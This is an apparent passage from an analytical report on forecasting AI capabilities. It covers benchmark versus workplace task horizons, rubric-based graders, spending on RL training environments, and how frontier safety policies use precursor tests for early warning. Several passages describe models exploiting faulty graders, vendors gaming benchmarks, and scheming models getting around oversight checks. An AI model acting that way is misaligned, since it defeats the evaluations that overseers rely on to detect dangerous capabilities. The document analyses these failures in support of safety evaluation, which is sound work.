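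Naam argues from OpenAI's data, and similar data from Google, that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. At 80% success, the time horizons Naam estimates from models' benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also compares the companies' records with the leading edge of the benchmark trend on 1 September, where the horizon is 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies workplace horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

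The largest ratios compare quantities that aren't equivalent. Naam got the 26.7 hours by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons, not by measuring it directly. The longest horizon that METR measured in November is almost the same, 27 hours, but that is for 50% success. With the average slope of METR's earlier software tasks, an 80% horizon is about a fifth as long as a 50% horizon, which would be 5.4 hours here.

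The comparison also depends heavily on the success rate chosen. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, so their 50% horizon must be a little below the middle of that range, or about 2.4 hours at METR's slope.

| Comparison | Benchmark horizon | OpenAI's internal tasks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% success, Naam's estimate for 1 September | 26.7 hours | 12 minutes | 133 |
| 80% success, calculated from METR's measurement | 5.4 hours | 12 minutes | 27 |
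| 50% success, METR's measurement | 27 hours | 2.4 hours | 11 |

The ratio of 33 that Naam gets by matching models is the better of Naam's two estimates, because it is close to the second row. The calculated rows are rough, partly because METR's longest horizon may come from a different company's model.

The ratio is so much larger at 80% because OpenAI's agents often fail even on very short tasks. With a 50% horizon of 2.4 hours and METR's slope, they should complete 89% of 12-minute tasks, but on Naam's figures they complete 80%. Some of those failures may have little to do with ability. Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks people give agents are impossible, for example because the agent can't access a file it needs. If 15% of tasks were impossible and METR's slope applied to the rest, the measured 80% horizon would be five times too short, but the 50% horizon would be only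 1.5 times too short. A classifier that mislabeled some successes as failures would have a similar effect.

The two sources also measure human time differently. METR timed skilled people who were mostly new to the task, while OpenAI estimated how long a person would need. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who knows the company's code, a task estimated at 12 minutes might take a newcomer an hour. Benchmark horizons are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler calculated a factor of 2.3 for errors in METR's human times, which would put the ratio of 11 between about 5 and 25.

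Even the low end of that range leaves a substantial gap, and OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original ones. Naam is therefore right that a 27-hour horizon on a benchmark doesn't mean that an agent can do half of a researcher's three-day jobs. But most of the tasks in OpenAI's records had outcomes that a classifier could find, so the gap is mainly between tidy and messy work, and it is much weaker evidence about work that needs judgment.

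Naam's other claim, that workplace horizons are growing much more slowly than forecast, depends even more on the choice of 80%. It rests on the change in OpenAI's 80% horizon from June to October. The rise in the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks from 23% to 46% multiplied the odds of success by 2.9. At METR's slope, that is about 1.75 doublings of the horizon in seven months, or one every four months, almost as fast as on METR's benchmark. Both results can be right if agents improved quickly on longer tasks but kept failing some of the short ones. Both also depend on which tasks researchers chose to delegate. The median researcher's use of agents, at list prices, rose from just over $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 in the November report. If some of the extra tasks were ones that researchers would previously have done themselves, the success rate understates how much the agents improved.

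There is no comparable record from Anthropic, whose models might be further ahead. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers.

### Parallel growth or a widening gap

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the skills it tracks rise together, while the philosopher Toby Ord argued that tasks nobody can verify follow a lower curve. Both claims can be true. If judgment reaches each level two years after programming does, for example, its curve is lower at every date, but the two skills still rise together. The claims conflict only if Ord's curve is also less steep, so that the gap widens.

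The evidence that models are worse at work that needs judgment is so far clearer than the evidence that they are improving at it more slowly. METR's measured time horizon on checkable tasks grew about tenfold in the year that models went from "clearly below" to "borderline above" the bar at designing evaluations, and nobody can say which improvement was larger. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (Lewis, 2026) explains why this problem is so common. A higher benchmark score usually shows that one model is better than another but not by how much. The same rise in score can reflect a large gain in ability or almost none, so the shapes of two curves are weak evidence of which ability grew faster.

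Time horizons avoid this problem only for tasks with a clear result. For other tasks, someone could record the dates when models first matched a typical researcher, and then an excellent one, at optimising code, scoring arguments and designing evaluations. The lag between skills should be about the same at both levels if the skills are growing in parallel, and longer at the excellent level if the gap is widening. This method requires only judgments of better or worse, which people can make even about work that has no numerical score.

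Epoch AI is similarly cautious about the speed-up since 2024. It found the speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, and the trend may not extend to tasks that are harder to verify. Anthropic's observation has the same weakness, because a company can only track skills that someone has found a way to measure, and those are easier to train. All of a company's tracked skills could improve together while the skills it had no test for lagged behind.

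### Tasks that nobody can specify in advance

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan raises the deeper difficulty that some tasks can't be specified in advance. A task can be hard to check even when everyone knows what success would be, as with developing a treatment that should still work in ten years. For other tasks, nobody can say what success would be until the work is well under way. For example, a museum's curators might ask a designer for an exhibition about the sea, then reject the first plan as too scientific and the second as too childish. They discover what they want through those rejections, so a verifier written on the first day would have rewarded the wrong exhibition.

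Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that benchmarks consist of well-defined tasks with easily verified results, whereas at work it can be unclear what task needs doing. The people who write a benchmark have already chosen the tasks, so a model could score 100% on a profession's benchmark without showing that it can decide which of those tasks to do.

Models may still be able to learn work that needs judgment. People learn it without a verifier, from clients' reactions and from watching more experienced colleagues. A developer could train an agent with simulated clients who change their minds, and reward it for asking good questions early. Whether this would carry over to real clients depends on how realistic the simulation is. The transfer studies with small models give some reason for doubt, since training in one simulated social setting sometimes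 made a model worse in another.

### Rewards for work that a program can't check

Human reviewers could in principle supply the missing rewards, but modern training involves far too many attempts for them to grade. Xiaomi's 2026 run used about 25,000 attempts per step. If a reviewer spent half an hour on each, one step would take about 12,500 hours, or about six years of full-time work. Developers therefore need an automatic way to grade attempts.

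One substitute is a rubric, a list of criteria that a grading model applies to each attempt. A rubric for designing an evaluation might give 2 points for clear instructions, 2 for a realistic time limit, 3 for resistance to cheating and 3 for measuring something that existing tests miss. A design that meets the first three criteria earns 7 of 10 points, or a reward of 0.7. Like partial credit in programming, this lets the model being trained learn even when no design is good enough to use.

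The criteria a grader can apply reliably are often the less important ones. A grader can easily recognise clear instructions, but needs knowledge of the field to decide whether a test would reveal anything new. A model trained on this rubric could soon score 0.7 on every attempt with designs that METR's staff would still reject. In that case, training would have improved how the model presents evaluations but not how it chooses what to measure.

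A grader's consistent mistakes do more damage to training than its random ones. Suppose a grader has to pass good arguments and fail bad ones, and gets 70% of each right. If its errors are random, good arguments pass 70% of the time and bad ones 30%, so the average difference in reward is 0.4 instead of 1. Training is slower but still moves the model toward good arguments. If the grader instead passes almost any argument that is long and confident, the model will learn to write long, confident arguments. METR found that models are worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This matters for training as well as testing, because models with that weakness would be the graders.

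The best measured effect among the studies covered so far comes from Yin and colleagues, who found that a grader trained on people's preferences improved a small model's conversation more than a mathematics verifier did. Rewards without an answer key can therefore produce real gains, but giving a pleasing answer to a single request is very different from making a sound decision about a year of research.

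*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* argues that model judges, human preferences and simulated research worlds will not be enough to extend such methods to research, and that evaluating this kind of work is notoriously hard. Its evidence is mostly the everyday experience of researchers, who often find that a model's experiment designs and new ideas need major changes before they can use them. That is useful evidence of what models can do now, but METR's ratings suggest that at least one skill of this sort improved noticeably within a year. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether graders, broader transfer or better pretraining produced that improvement.

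## Spending on training environments as a forecast of where skills will rise

AI companies reveal little about how they train their models, but they buy many of their training tasks from outside suppliers, and some prices and contract sizes are public. If the amount of training largely determines which skills improve, these purchases could show which skills will improve before any test does.

### What developers buy

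Barber and Denain's interviews, published in early 2026, describe the market in detail. Suppliers sell RL environments with tasks, each made up of a prompt and a grader. The simplest environment is a repository, which holds a program's files, with a fault to repair. Others are working copies of websites and office software. In a copy of Airbnb, a model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. In a copy of Excel, it might build a table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a reference solution. One such copy can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a programming environment often contains only one task because setting up another repository is cheap.

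Developers use the environments mainly for reinforcement learning. An employee of one supplier estimated that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to 1. Developers also save a model's successful attempts and use them for supervised fine-tuning, which one founder said was more popular with companies behind the leaders. Suppliers often can't tell which use a customer has in mind.

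Buyers usually want tasks that the model passes at least 2 or 3% of the time, but one interviewee suggested a mix in which the model passes some tasks 30% of the time, some 5% and some never, since the hardest may become learnable as training goes on. A developer might drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time, so environments become less useful as models improve. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) reports an estimate by Jerry Wu, who runs Halluminate, a supplier of environments for financial work, that environments have to double in complexity every six to eight months to stay useful.

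### Prices

| Item | Usual price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, and rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | Up to about $300,000 |
| Supply contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter |

These prices date from around the start of 2026. Developers pay four to five times as much for an exclusive deal on an environment, according to two founders whom Barber and Denain interviewed separately. Chinese prices are similar. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports about 10,000 yuan, or roughly $1,400, for a complete recording of a workplace task.

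The website copies are cheap by the standards of AI development. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI had bought hundreds of them to train its ChatGPT agent. At $20,000 each, 300 copies would cost $6 million. Training on a task can cost more than buying it. Mechanize, a supplier of programming environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing per task, so a badly made task can waste more than its purchase price.

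### How much developers spend

In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026), by the venture capital firm Wing VC, put Anthropic's spending on programming and computer-use environments at only tens of millions of dollars a year and projected that it would grow three to five times into 2026. Even from $90 million, fivefold growth would bring it to only $450 million. Both figures could be accurate, since companies don't always carry out the plans they discuss.

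By July, Wing VC had invested in Bespoke Labs, another supplier (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). This financial interest is a reason to distrust Wing VC's growth forecast in particular, since an investor in suppliers benefits if people expect the market to grow.

Later figures are larger but cover more than environments. In July, Xu (许) reported in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈* that SemiAnalysis expected AI labs' data budgets to exceed $10 billion in 2026. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) describes a Forbes report that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, but Forbes gave no separate figure for environments.

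Company valuations are weaker evidence still, because they show what investors expect but little about what developers have bought. TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？* reports that the valuation of AfterQuery, a training-data supplier, rose from $300 million in April 2026 to $3.2 billion in September. Halluminate's sales are more informative, because they come from work already delivered and paid for. Wu told Fortune that the nine-person company was earning at an annual rate in the mid-eight figures, roughly $50 million, and that four of the five leading American developers of closed models were customers. If one small supplier in one field earns that much, Wing VC's January figure for Anthropic was probably well out of date by October.

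Spending on environments is still small beside spending on computing. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion. Together these come to about $19 billion in nine months, and $1 billion for a year of environments would be at most about 5% of that. Some of the computing serves customers, so the percentage would be higher relative to training compute alone.

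### What a leading indicator needs

So far, spending on training environments has none of the three advantages that make building permits a useful leading indicator of new housing. Officials count permits separately for each area, construction usually follows within a predictable time, and decades of records show how often permits led to houses.

No major developer publishes its spending by domain. The people interviewed gave only a direction, such as "growing" or "shrinking", and each of them sees a small part of the market.

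The delay between a purchase and an improvement is also unknown. Wu's estimate suggests that an environment loses much of its value for training the best models within six to eight months unless someone makes it harder. But Kourabi and Patel say that developers reuse website copies later and feed recordings of old attempts into new training, so one purchase can affect several generations of models. The delay can also be very short, as when OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof 11 days after it began training the model that found it.

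A record of correct and false alarms is hard to build because nearly every well-measured skill improved in 2026, so almost any prediction of improvement would have been right, whatever developers spent on the domain. Spending is predictive only if the domains that attract money improve faster than other domains.

One small result connects training tasks to a gain. The supplier Mercor says that specialists prepared 1,928 tasks to train Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The model's success rate on a separate benchmark of 480 tasks rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. At the usual prices, the training tasks would cost between $0.4 million and $3.9 million, or $35,000 to $345,000 for each percentage point. Mercor was describing its own product, and the benchmark may closely resemble the training tasks even though it is separate. With similar results for many domains, a forecaster could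 begin to estimate gains from spending.

### The forecast for 2026

Barber and Denain's interviewees expected demand to grow most for longer tasks and for enterprise workflows, which are office work such as updating customer records or filing expenses. One founder thought enterprise workflows would "explode" during the year.

Money now seems to be going into training environments. Deeptune, Halluminate and Plato all build simulated workplaces, and between March and October they announced funding rounds of $43 million, $30 million and $16 million. Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, names Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, among Plato's backers. In February Scale AI, an older data company, wrote that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved RL environments.

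It is harder to tell whether the skills followed.

| Domain | Demand for tasks, early 2026 | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | Growing | OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour research tasks: 23% (March), 46% (October) |
| Computer use | Growing | OSWorld: 66.3% (early 2026), against about 72% for people |
| Office work | Growing | GDPval: 71% (January); company due diligence: 51% (August) |
| Mathematics | Possibly shrinking | FrontierMath Tier 4: 38% (March), 98% (later in 2026) |
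| Reading clocks | Not mentioned | ClockBench: about 50% (March), 66.7% (September) |

The forecast did best on longer tasks. From March to October, the odds of success for OpenAI's agents grew by a factor of about 2.5 per six months. But the odds of reading a clock correctly doubled in six months, and the interviewees did not mention clocks. Although the two tests are too different for a precise comparison, a domain with no visible market improved roughly as fast as one that attracted a great deal of money.

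OSWorld scores can't show whether spending predicts gains in computer use, because the best score was already near the human level when the interviews appeared, which left little room for improvement. The purchases of website copies may have contributed to the earlier rise, but the public didn't learn how many OpenAI had bought until January 2026, too late for the number to serve as a warning.

The starting and later scores for office work come from different tests. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, covers 44 occupations with tasks such as preparing a tax return or a set of slides. Experts compare the model's work with a human professional's, and judged GPT-5.2's to be as good or better 71% of the time. Halluminate's August benchmark tested seven leading models on 88 tasks based on real company acquisitions, and the best model averaged 51%. These tasks are much messier than GDPval's. In one, the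 model had to revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes while the terms of the deal kept changing. Models left out required changes, chose the wrong method of analysis or relied on outdated information.

The lower score therefore shows neither that models got worse at office work nor that they are progressing rapidly on long office tasks. Halluminate also has a reason to look for tasks that models fail, since it sells training meant to fix those failures. Running the August benchmark on the models of January 2026 would test the forecast better than either score does.

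### Mathematics as a check

Spending on training environments failed most clearly as a forecast in mathematics. One interviewee said that demand for mathematics tasks "might be shrinking", and in the same year AI models proved some of the most famous open conjectures. Scores on FrontierMath also rose, and corrections to the test explain only part of the increase. A forecaster who relied on spending from early 2026 would have expected mathematics to fall behind office work.

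The most likely reason is that spending depends on how expensive tasks are to make, and mathematics tasks are cheap because they don't require a copy of a website. Suppose a mathematics problem costs $20 and an office task costs $1,000. A developer that trains on 50,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 office tasks spends $1 million on mathematics and $5 million on office work, even though it trains on ten times as many mathematics problems. When a proof checker such as Lean can do the grading, the developer may not have to buy anything.

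Earlier spending could have helped too. Kourabi and Patel say that the OpenAI model that won gold at the 2025 Olympiad had benefited from large amounts of mathematics and programming data. A developer that already owns many problems can keep using the harder ones without buying more. Better pretraining or transfer from other domains might also have improved mathematical skill without any spending on mathematics. The public figures aren't enough to separate these causes, but under any of them skill could rise rapidly while purchases fell.

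The number of tasks in each domain, multiplied by the computing spent on each task, would be a better measure of training effort than the amount paid to suppliers, because the same spending on environments could go with very different amounts of training. At the prices above, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each or five million at $200. By Mechanize's estimate, training on them would take $1.2 billion of computing in the first case and $12 billion in the second.

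### Training that leaves no purchase

Much training material is never sold on the market. Barber and Denain heard that developers had recently moved substantially more of the work in-house, to avoid suppliers' margins and keep their priorities secret. Some companies get environments through partnerships. For example, Anthropic works with Benchling, a maker of laboratory software, on biology workflows, and OpenAI works with Shopify and Stripe on shopping. Google has its own spreadsheet, email and map programs, so it doesn't need to pay anyone to copy them.

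Developers can also collect programming tasks automatically. SWE-rebench, a public project, started with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It kept those with a clear description and usable tests, which left 21,336 tasks. DeepSeek used 24,667 tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Buying that many tasks at the suppliers' prices would have cost between $5 million and $49 million, but an outsider tracking contracts would have seen no purchase.

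Spending on training environments is most secret in the domains where advance notice would be most valuable. According to EconoTimes, the newsletter ChinaTalk warned that environments for cybersecurity or biology could have dangerous uses, but its investigation did not establish that American suppliers had sold any to Chinese labs. Spending on ordinary programming environments can also improve hazardous skills. If Anthropic is right that Claude Mythos Preview learned to write exploits through general improvements in coding and reasoning, a complete record of the company's purchases by domain could have shown no unusual spending on cybersecurity.

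### Money that follows skills, and money that buys scores

Even a good match between spending and improvement wouldn't prove that the spending caused the improvement. The minimum pass rate means that developers mostly buy tasks for skills their models have begun to show. They also favour programming partly because earlier training on it worked. Developers may therefore be spending on skills that were already improving and would have kept improving without the money.

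A forecast based on spending can still be accurate in that case, because it only requires spending and skill to move together. But it would add little for anyone with access to the model, who could sample the hard tasks directly and see the first successes before a supplier received an order. Spending would be most useful to people without that access, and they would learn more from contracts that revealed the starting pass rate than from the price.

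Some purchases improve scores without improving the skill. Interviewees complained of hastily made website copies full of faults, and a model can learn to exploit a faulty grader. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) reports that Chinese data companies sell practice sets drawn from the same sources as public benchmarks, and reword test questions to help customers raise their scores. Spending would then seem to predict benchmark results very well, although the model might be no better at the work.

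Buyers guard against unhelpful data with ablation experiments, in which they train one copy of a model with a supplier's data and another without it, then compare the two. Huxiu reports that large Chinese developers now do this for each supplier and permanently drop those whose data doesn't help. The results could serve as a leading indicator because they record the number of tasks, the measured gain and the failures, but the developers keep them private.

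### Patel's argument about pre-baked skills

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (not the SemiAnalysis analyst of the same surname) made a much broader forecast based on the same market. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that developers were "pre-baking" skills into models, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. People don't rehearse every program they might use, because they can learn on the job. Patel reasoned that pre-baking is pointless if models will soon be able to do the same, and that if they won't, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not close. Patel defines AGI roughly as AI able to do 95% of knowledge work.

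Patel gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that a developer could easily train a model to do this. But each lab prepares its slides differently, and a job contains hundreds of such small tasks, so building a training procedure for each would cost more than it was worth.

Patel also addressed the argument that today's training only has to produce an automated AI researcher, which could then solve the problem of learning on the job. Such a researcher wouldn't need to make a consultant's slides, so Patel took spending on training for that kind of task as evidence that developers expect their models to keep generalising poorly.

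Environments cost little compared with the revenue the skills bring in, which weakens that inference. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. At that rate, $1 billion a year on environments would be about 3% of revenue, a sensible price for better spreadsheet skills even if the company expected them to be obsolete in two years. Patel accepted that training a skill once can be more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately, but thought that most jobs depend too much on company-specific knowledge. A commenter on the post suggested that enough varied environments might teach models to cope with unfamiliar situations in general, much as pretraining on varied text gave them general knowledge.

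If Patel is right about learning, spending should be a good forecast of which skills improve, since little would improve without its own training. The forecast should get worse as training broadens if the commenter is right, because skills that nobody paid for would also improve. Progress in clock reading and mathematics seems to fit the commenter's view better, but developers may have trained both skills on tasks they made themselves.

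In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November 2026, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was the speed of progress in mathematics. That progress weakens the inference from "developers still have to train each skill" to "the most capable systems are far off", because a developer that can train the skills of AI research directly may not need a model that learns everything else on the job. It doesn't refute the argument about pre-baked skills, since mathematics is unusually easy to practise and check.

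## What the evidence implies for early-warning tasks

If a developer can train a hard skill directly, the skill may arrive before easier ones improve, or soon after. Either case is a problem for AI companies' safety policies, which use easier tests to tell when a dangerous ability is close.

### How safety policies use easier tasks

Most companies' policies describe levels of dangerous capability and use test results to decide whether a model has reached one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Safeguards take time to build, so a company also needs to know when a model is getting close to a level. Google DeepMind (2024) planned to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to give notice before a model reached one.

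The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds alert thresholds, which should go off if a model might reach a critical level before its next full assessment. The margin this leaves is called a safety buffer. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the alert thresholds. It also now tracks some lower levels with significant but less severe risks.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of risk. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach. For AI self-improvement, a model reaches High when its help is equivalent to giving each OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer, and Critical when it can fully automate research. OpenAI treats High as an "earlier milestone" by which it should have made significant progress on the safeguards that Critical will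 require.

Anthropic has moved away from fixed tests. Its 2023 policy required stronger safeguards once a model could survive and copy itself unaided. In 2024 the company turned that threshold into a checkpoint that triggered only more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, so its staff have to argue from all the available evidence. The policy also suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be worth adding ahead of the one for automated research.

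Pistillo and Stix want a stricter scheme, in which each precursor is a necessary step towards the next. They borrow the idea from event trees, which engineers use to trace how accidents in nuclear plants could unfold. Their main example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals it isn't supposed to have. They argue that a system must be able to reason that people can affect it before it can reason about undermining their oversight. Developers would report each precursor to a government AI safety institute as soon as they found it, before releasing the model.

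### Missed alarms and late alarms

A precursor test can fail to give useful warning in two ways. A model may learn the hard skill before the precursor, which is a missed alarm. It may also learn them in the expected order but too close together for anyone to prepare, which is a late alarm.

There is much better evidence that warnings can come late than that a hazardous skill can arrive before one it depends on. The cybersecurity and biology results contain no clear example of the second problem, but Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits.

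If time horizons double at a steady rate, the notice that a precursor gives is easy to calculate:

warning time = log₂(length of hard task ÷ length of precursor task) × doubling time

Suppose the hard task takes an expert eight hours and the precursor takes two, and the tester uses a 50% threshold for both. The hard task is four times as long, so the precursor gives two doublings of warning. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months for cybersecurity, which gives 16 months of warning. Its February 2026 estimate was 4.7 months, which gives 9.4. Leaving any one model out of the later estimate puts it between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and the warning between 8.2 and 10 months.

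Part of that time passes before a test detects that the model has crossed the precursor threshold. The table assumes that the model crosses it just after a test, that the next test is six months later, and that safeguards then take six months to build.

| Months until the hard skill arrives | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| When the model crosses the precursor threshold | 16 | 9.4 |
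| When the next test detects it | 10 | 3.4 |
| When the safeguards are ready | 4 | 2.6 months too late |

To get 16 months' warning at the faster rate, the tester would need to replace the two-hour precursor with a 45-minute one, about an eleventh as long as the hard task. A model that jumped seven months ahead of the trend would still cut the warning to nine months.

The calculation also gives a generous estimate of the warning time because it counts the hard skill as absent until the model succeeds half the time. With the average slope of METR's software tasks, a model that succeeds on half of two-hour tasks also succeeds on 23% of eight-hour ones. That rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, in which case the precursor gives no warning.

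On 7 August 2026, OpenAI got a late warning of sorts when it determined that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company slowed its work because of this evidence and a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems and expanded monitoring, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached Critical.

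The 2025 framework had not specified safeguards for that level, and it committed OpenAI to halt development until OpenAI had specified them. The tests therefore gave warning in time for OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards for release, but only after it needed stronger ones for its own training. Biology went better, because OpenAI described its additional safeguards in June 2025, while its models were still approaching the High level.

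### Whether a rising floor gives warning

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind give a reason to expect some warning even when a developer trains one skill heavily. They argue that complex catastrophic acts, such as planning a biological attack, usually require reasoning, coding and knowledge of the field together rather than a single narrow skill. A rise in the general floor, the level a model reaches across all skills, would therefore show that such acts were becoming more feasible.

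Suppose an act requires three skills, and a model's chance of success is the product of its success rates on each. A developer then trains the model on one of these skills, raising its success rate on that skill from 30% to 90%.

| Success rate on the other two skills | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 50% each | 7.5% | 22.5% |
| 90% each | 24% | 73% |

Training triples the chance of success in both rows, but the model passes the 50% threshold only where the floor was already high. A low floor is therefore somewhat reassuring. A high floor shows that training one more skill could be enough to pass the threshold, but it doesn't show when a developer will do that training. In the high-floor row, the floor also stays at 90% throughout training, so a tester who tracked only the floor would miss the change. Morris and colleagues likewise warn that jagged spikes could surprise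 anyone who watches the floor alone.

The argument is strongest for harm that a model causes by itself. As Morris and colleagues note, an uneven system may depend on people to fill its gaps. That makes it less likely to escape human control, but it doesn't prevent misuse, because a malicious user may already have the skills that the model lacks. For example, someone who can plan an attack but can't write exploits only needs a model that can write them.

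The choice of skills in the floor also matters. Leading models were still misreading about half of the clocks on ClockBench when Mythos Preview was learning to write exploits, so a floor that included clock reading would have looked reassuringly low. A useful floor would cover only the skills that a particular harmful act requires, which means identifying those skills, much as Pistillo and Stix propose.

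### Testing the hard task itself

There are several ways to rely less on precursors. They differ in cost and in which kind of failure they address.

| Remedy | Missed alarm | Late alarm | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the hard task directly | Helps | Little help alone | Long tasks and secure test systems |
| Make many attempts | Helps | Helps | Computing |
| Train a copy in the hazardous domain | Helps most | Helps | A large training run and a dangerous model |
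| Choose necessary precursors | Helps | Little help | Expert analysis of every route to the skill |
| Disclose training domains | Helps direct testing | Helps direct testing | Trade secrets |
| Retest later checkpoints | Little help alone | Helps | Staff time and computing |

A direct test doesn't depend on any assumption about the order of skills, but it takes a lot of computing. In its simulated networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the limit it uses to estimate time horizons, and thinks models would probably do better with even more. Testing dangerous skills also requires containment. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors. In biology, testers can't safely let a model carry out the real task, so they use a harmless substitute. They then have to assume that the two require the same skills, which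 is the kind of assumption direct testing was supposed to avoid.

Waiting until a model passes the hard test half the time also gives no advance warning. Testers can get some warning by running the test many times and looking for the first rare successes, since reinforcement learning can build on a pass rate of 2 or 3%. Ten attempts are too few, because the 95% upper confidence limit on the true success rate of a model that fails all ten is still 26%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row, or 30 billion tokens at 100 million per attempt.

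Companies have not always given their models even a few attempts at each task. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024, in a log of changes to its policy (Anthropic, 2026), that some of its tests had not used best-of-N, which takes the best of several attempts. It thought this was unlikely to have hidden much ability.

A developer may still be able to train a model to do a task it has failed thousands of times, as Sun and colleagues showed with factory puzzles. Testing a model many times can also make it seem more dangerous than it is, because one success in 300 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt succeeded. In cybersecurity, however, an attacker usually can tell.

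### Training a copy before judging the model incapable

The most direct way to find out whether targeted training could produce a dangerous skill is to try it on a copy of the model, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss. This test matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't control what others train them to do. For a closed model, the test shows what the developer's own next training run might produce.

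The copy could be more dangerous than anything the company plans to release, so the company has to protect it from theft. Few outside testers could do this work, since they would need the model's weights, good training tasks and a lot of computing power. If the copy fails, the result is hard to interpret, because it may have had too little training, as OpenAI's may have. The test is therefore much better at showing that a skill is within reach than at ruling it out.

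AI research may be an exception. Google expects that other groups may work much harder than its own testers to bring out most of the dangerous skills. It doesn't expect this for AI research, where it is already trying as hard as anyone, so it can also use its own rate of progress as evidence. But that evidence can come late. OpenAI's definition of Critical self-improvement includes several months of progress at five times the 2024 rate, which the company calls a lagging indicator.

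### Precursors that the hard skill really requires

Testers could use only precursors that the hard task requires, but the precursors most certain to be required are often the least informative. In Pistillo and Stix's example, a burglar must be able to hold the tools, but nearly everyone else can too. The ability to pick locks is a much better warning sign, but a burglar who steals the combination doesn't need it.

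Language models have the same problem. Writing an exploit clearly requires some understanding of code, but models passed that level years ago. Models can more easily do without the more advanced precursors, especially when they have tools. Even the scheming example may have a gap, because a model rewarded in training for getting around a check might learn to do so out of habit, without reasoning about who was overseeing it.

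Testers can reduce this risk by monitoring several routes to the same skill and acting when a model can use any one of them. For the three-train journey, they would test both reading the timetable and writing a script to search it. This takes expert work for every hazardous skill, and a model may still find a route that nobody thought of.

### Disclosing training and retesting checkpoints

Testers could choose much better tests if they knew what a developer had been training. Even a short confidential list of domains, with the number of tasks and the starting pass rate in each, would show them where to look for a spike in capability. Pistillo and Stix propose that safety institutes receive information about precursors under strict security, and the same arrangement could cover information about training.

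Companies have commercial reasons not to disclose details of their training. Anthropic's policy allows it to remove details of its training methods from its public risk reports, though it must say that it has done so. The policy guarantees a full outside review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has passed the threshold for automated AI research. Another skill may cross its own threshold well before a model reaches that one. Disclosure would also miss skills that come from related training, as Anthropic says exploit writing did in Mythos Preview.

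Retesting can catch changes that occur after a model's first assessment. These can be considerable, as AISI found with a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview. Testing more often takes more staff time, and in 2024 Anthropic lengthened its maximum interval between tests from three months to six because frequent deadlines left too little time for more thorough work. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, horizons grow by a factor of 1.6 in three months and 2.4 in six.

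After a round of post-training, Google screens the model for meaningful change, using evidence such as its size and its scores on general benchmarks. It may also run shortened versions of its early-warning tests. General benchmarks are a weak screen for targeted training, because a narrow skill can improve sharply while general scores barely change. The shortened tests would be more likely to catch such a gain, so it would be safer to run them on every checkpoint, even when general scores look unchanged.

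### The value of a high score and of a low one

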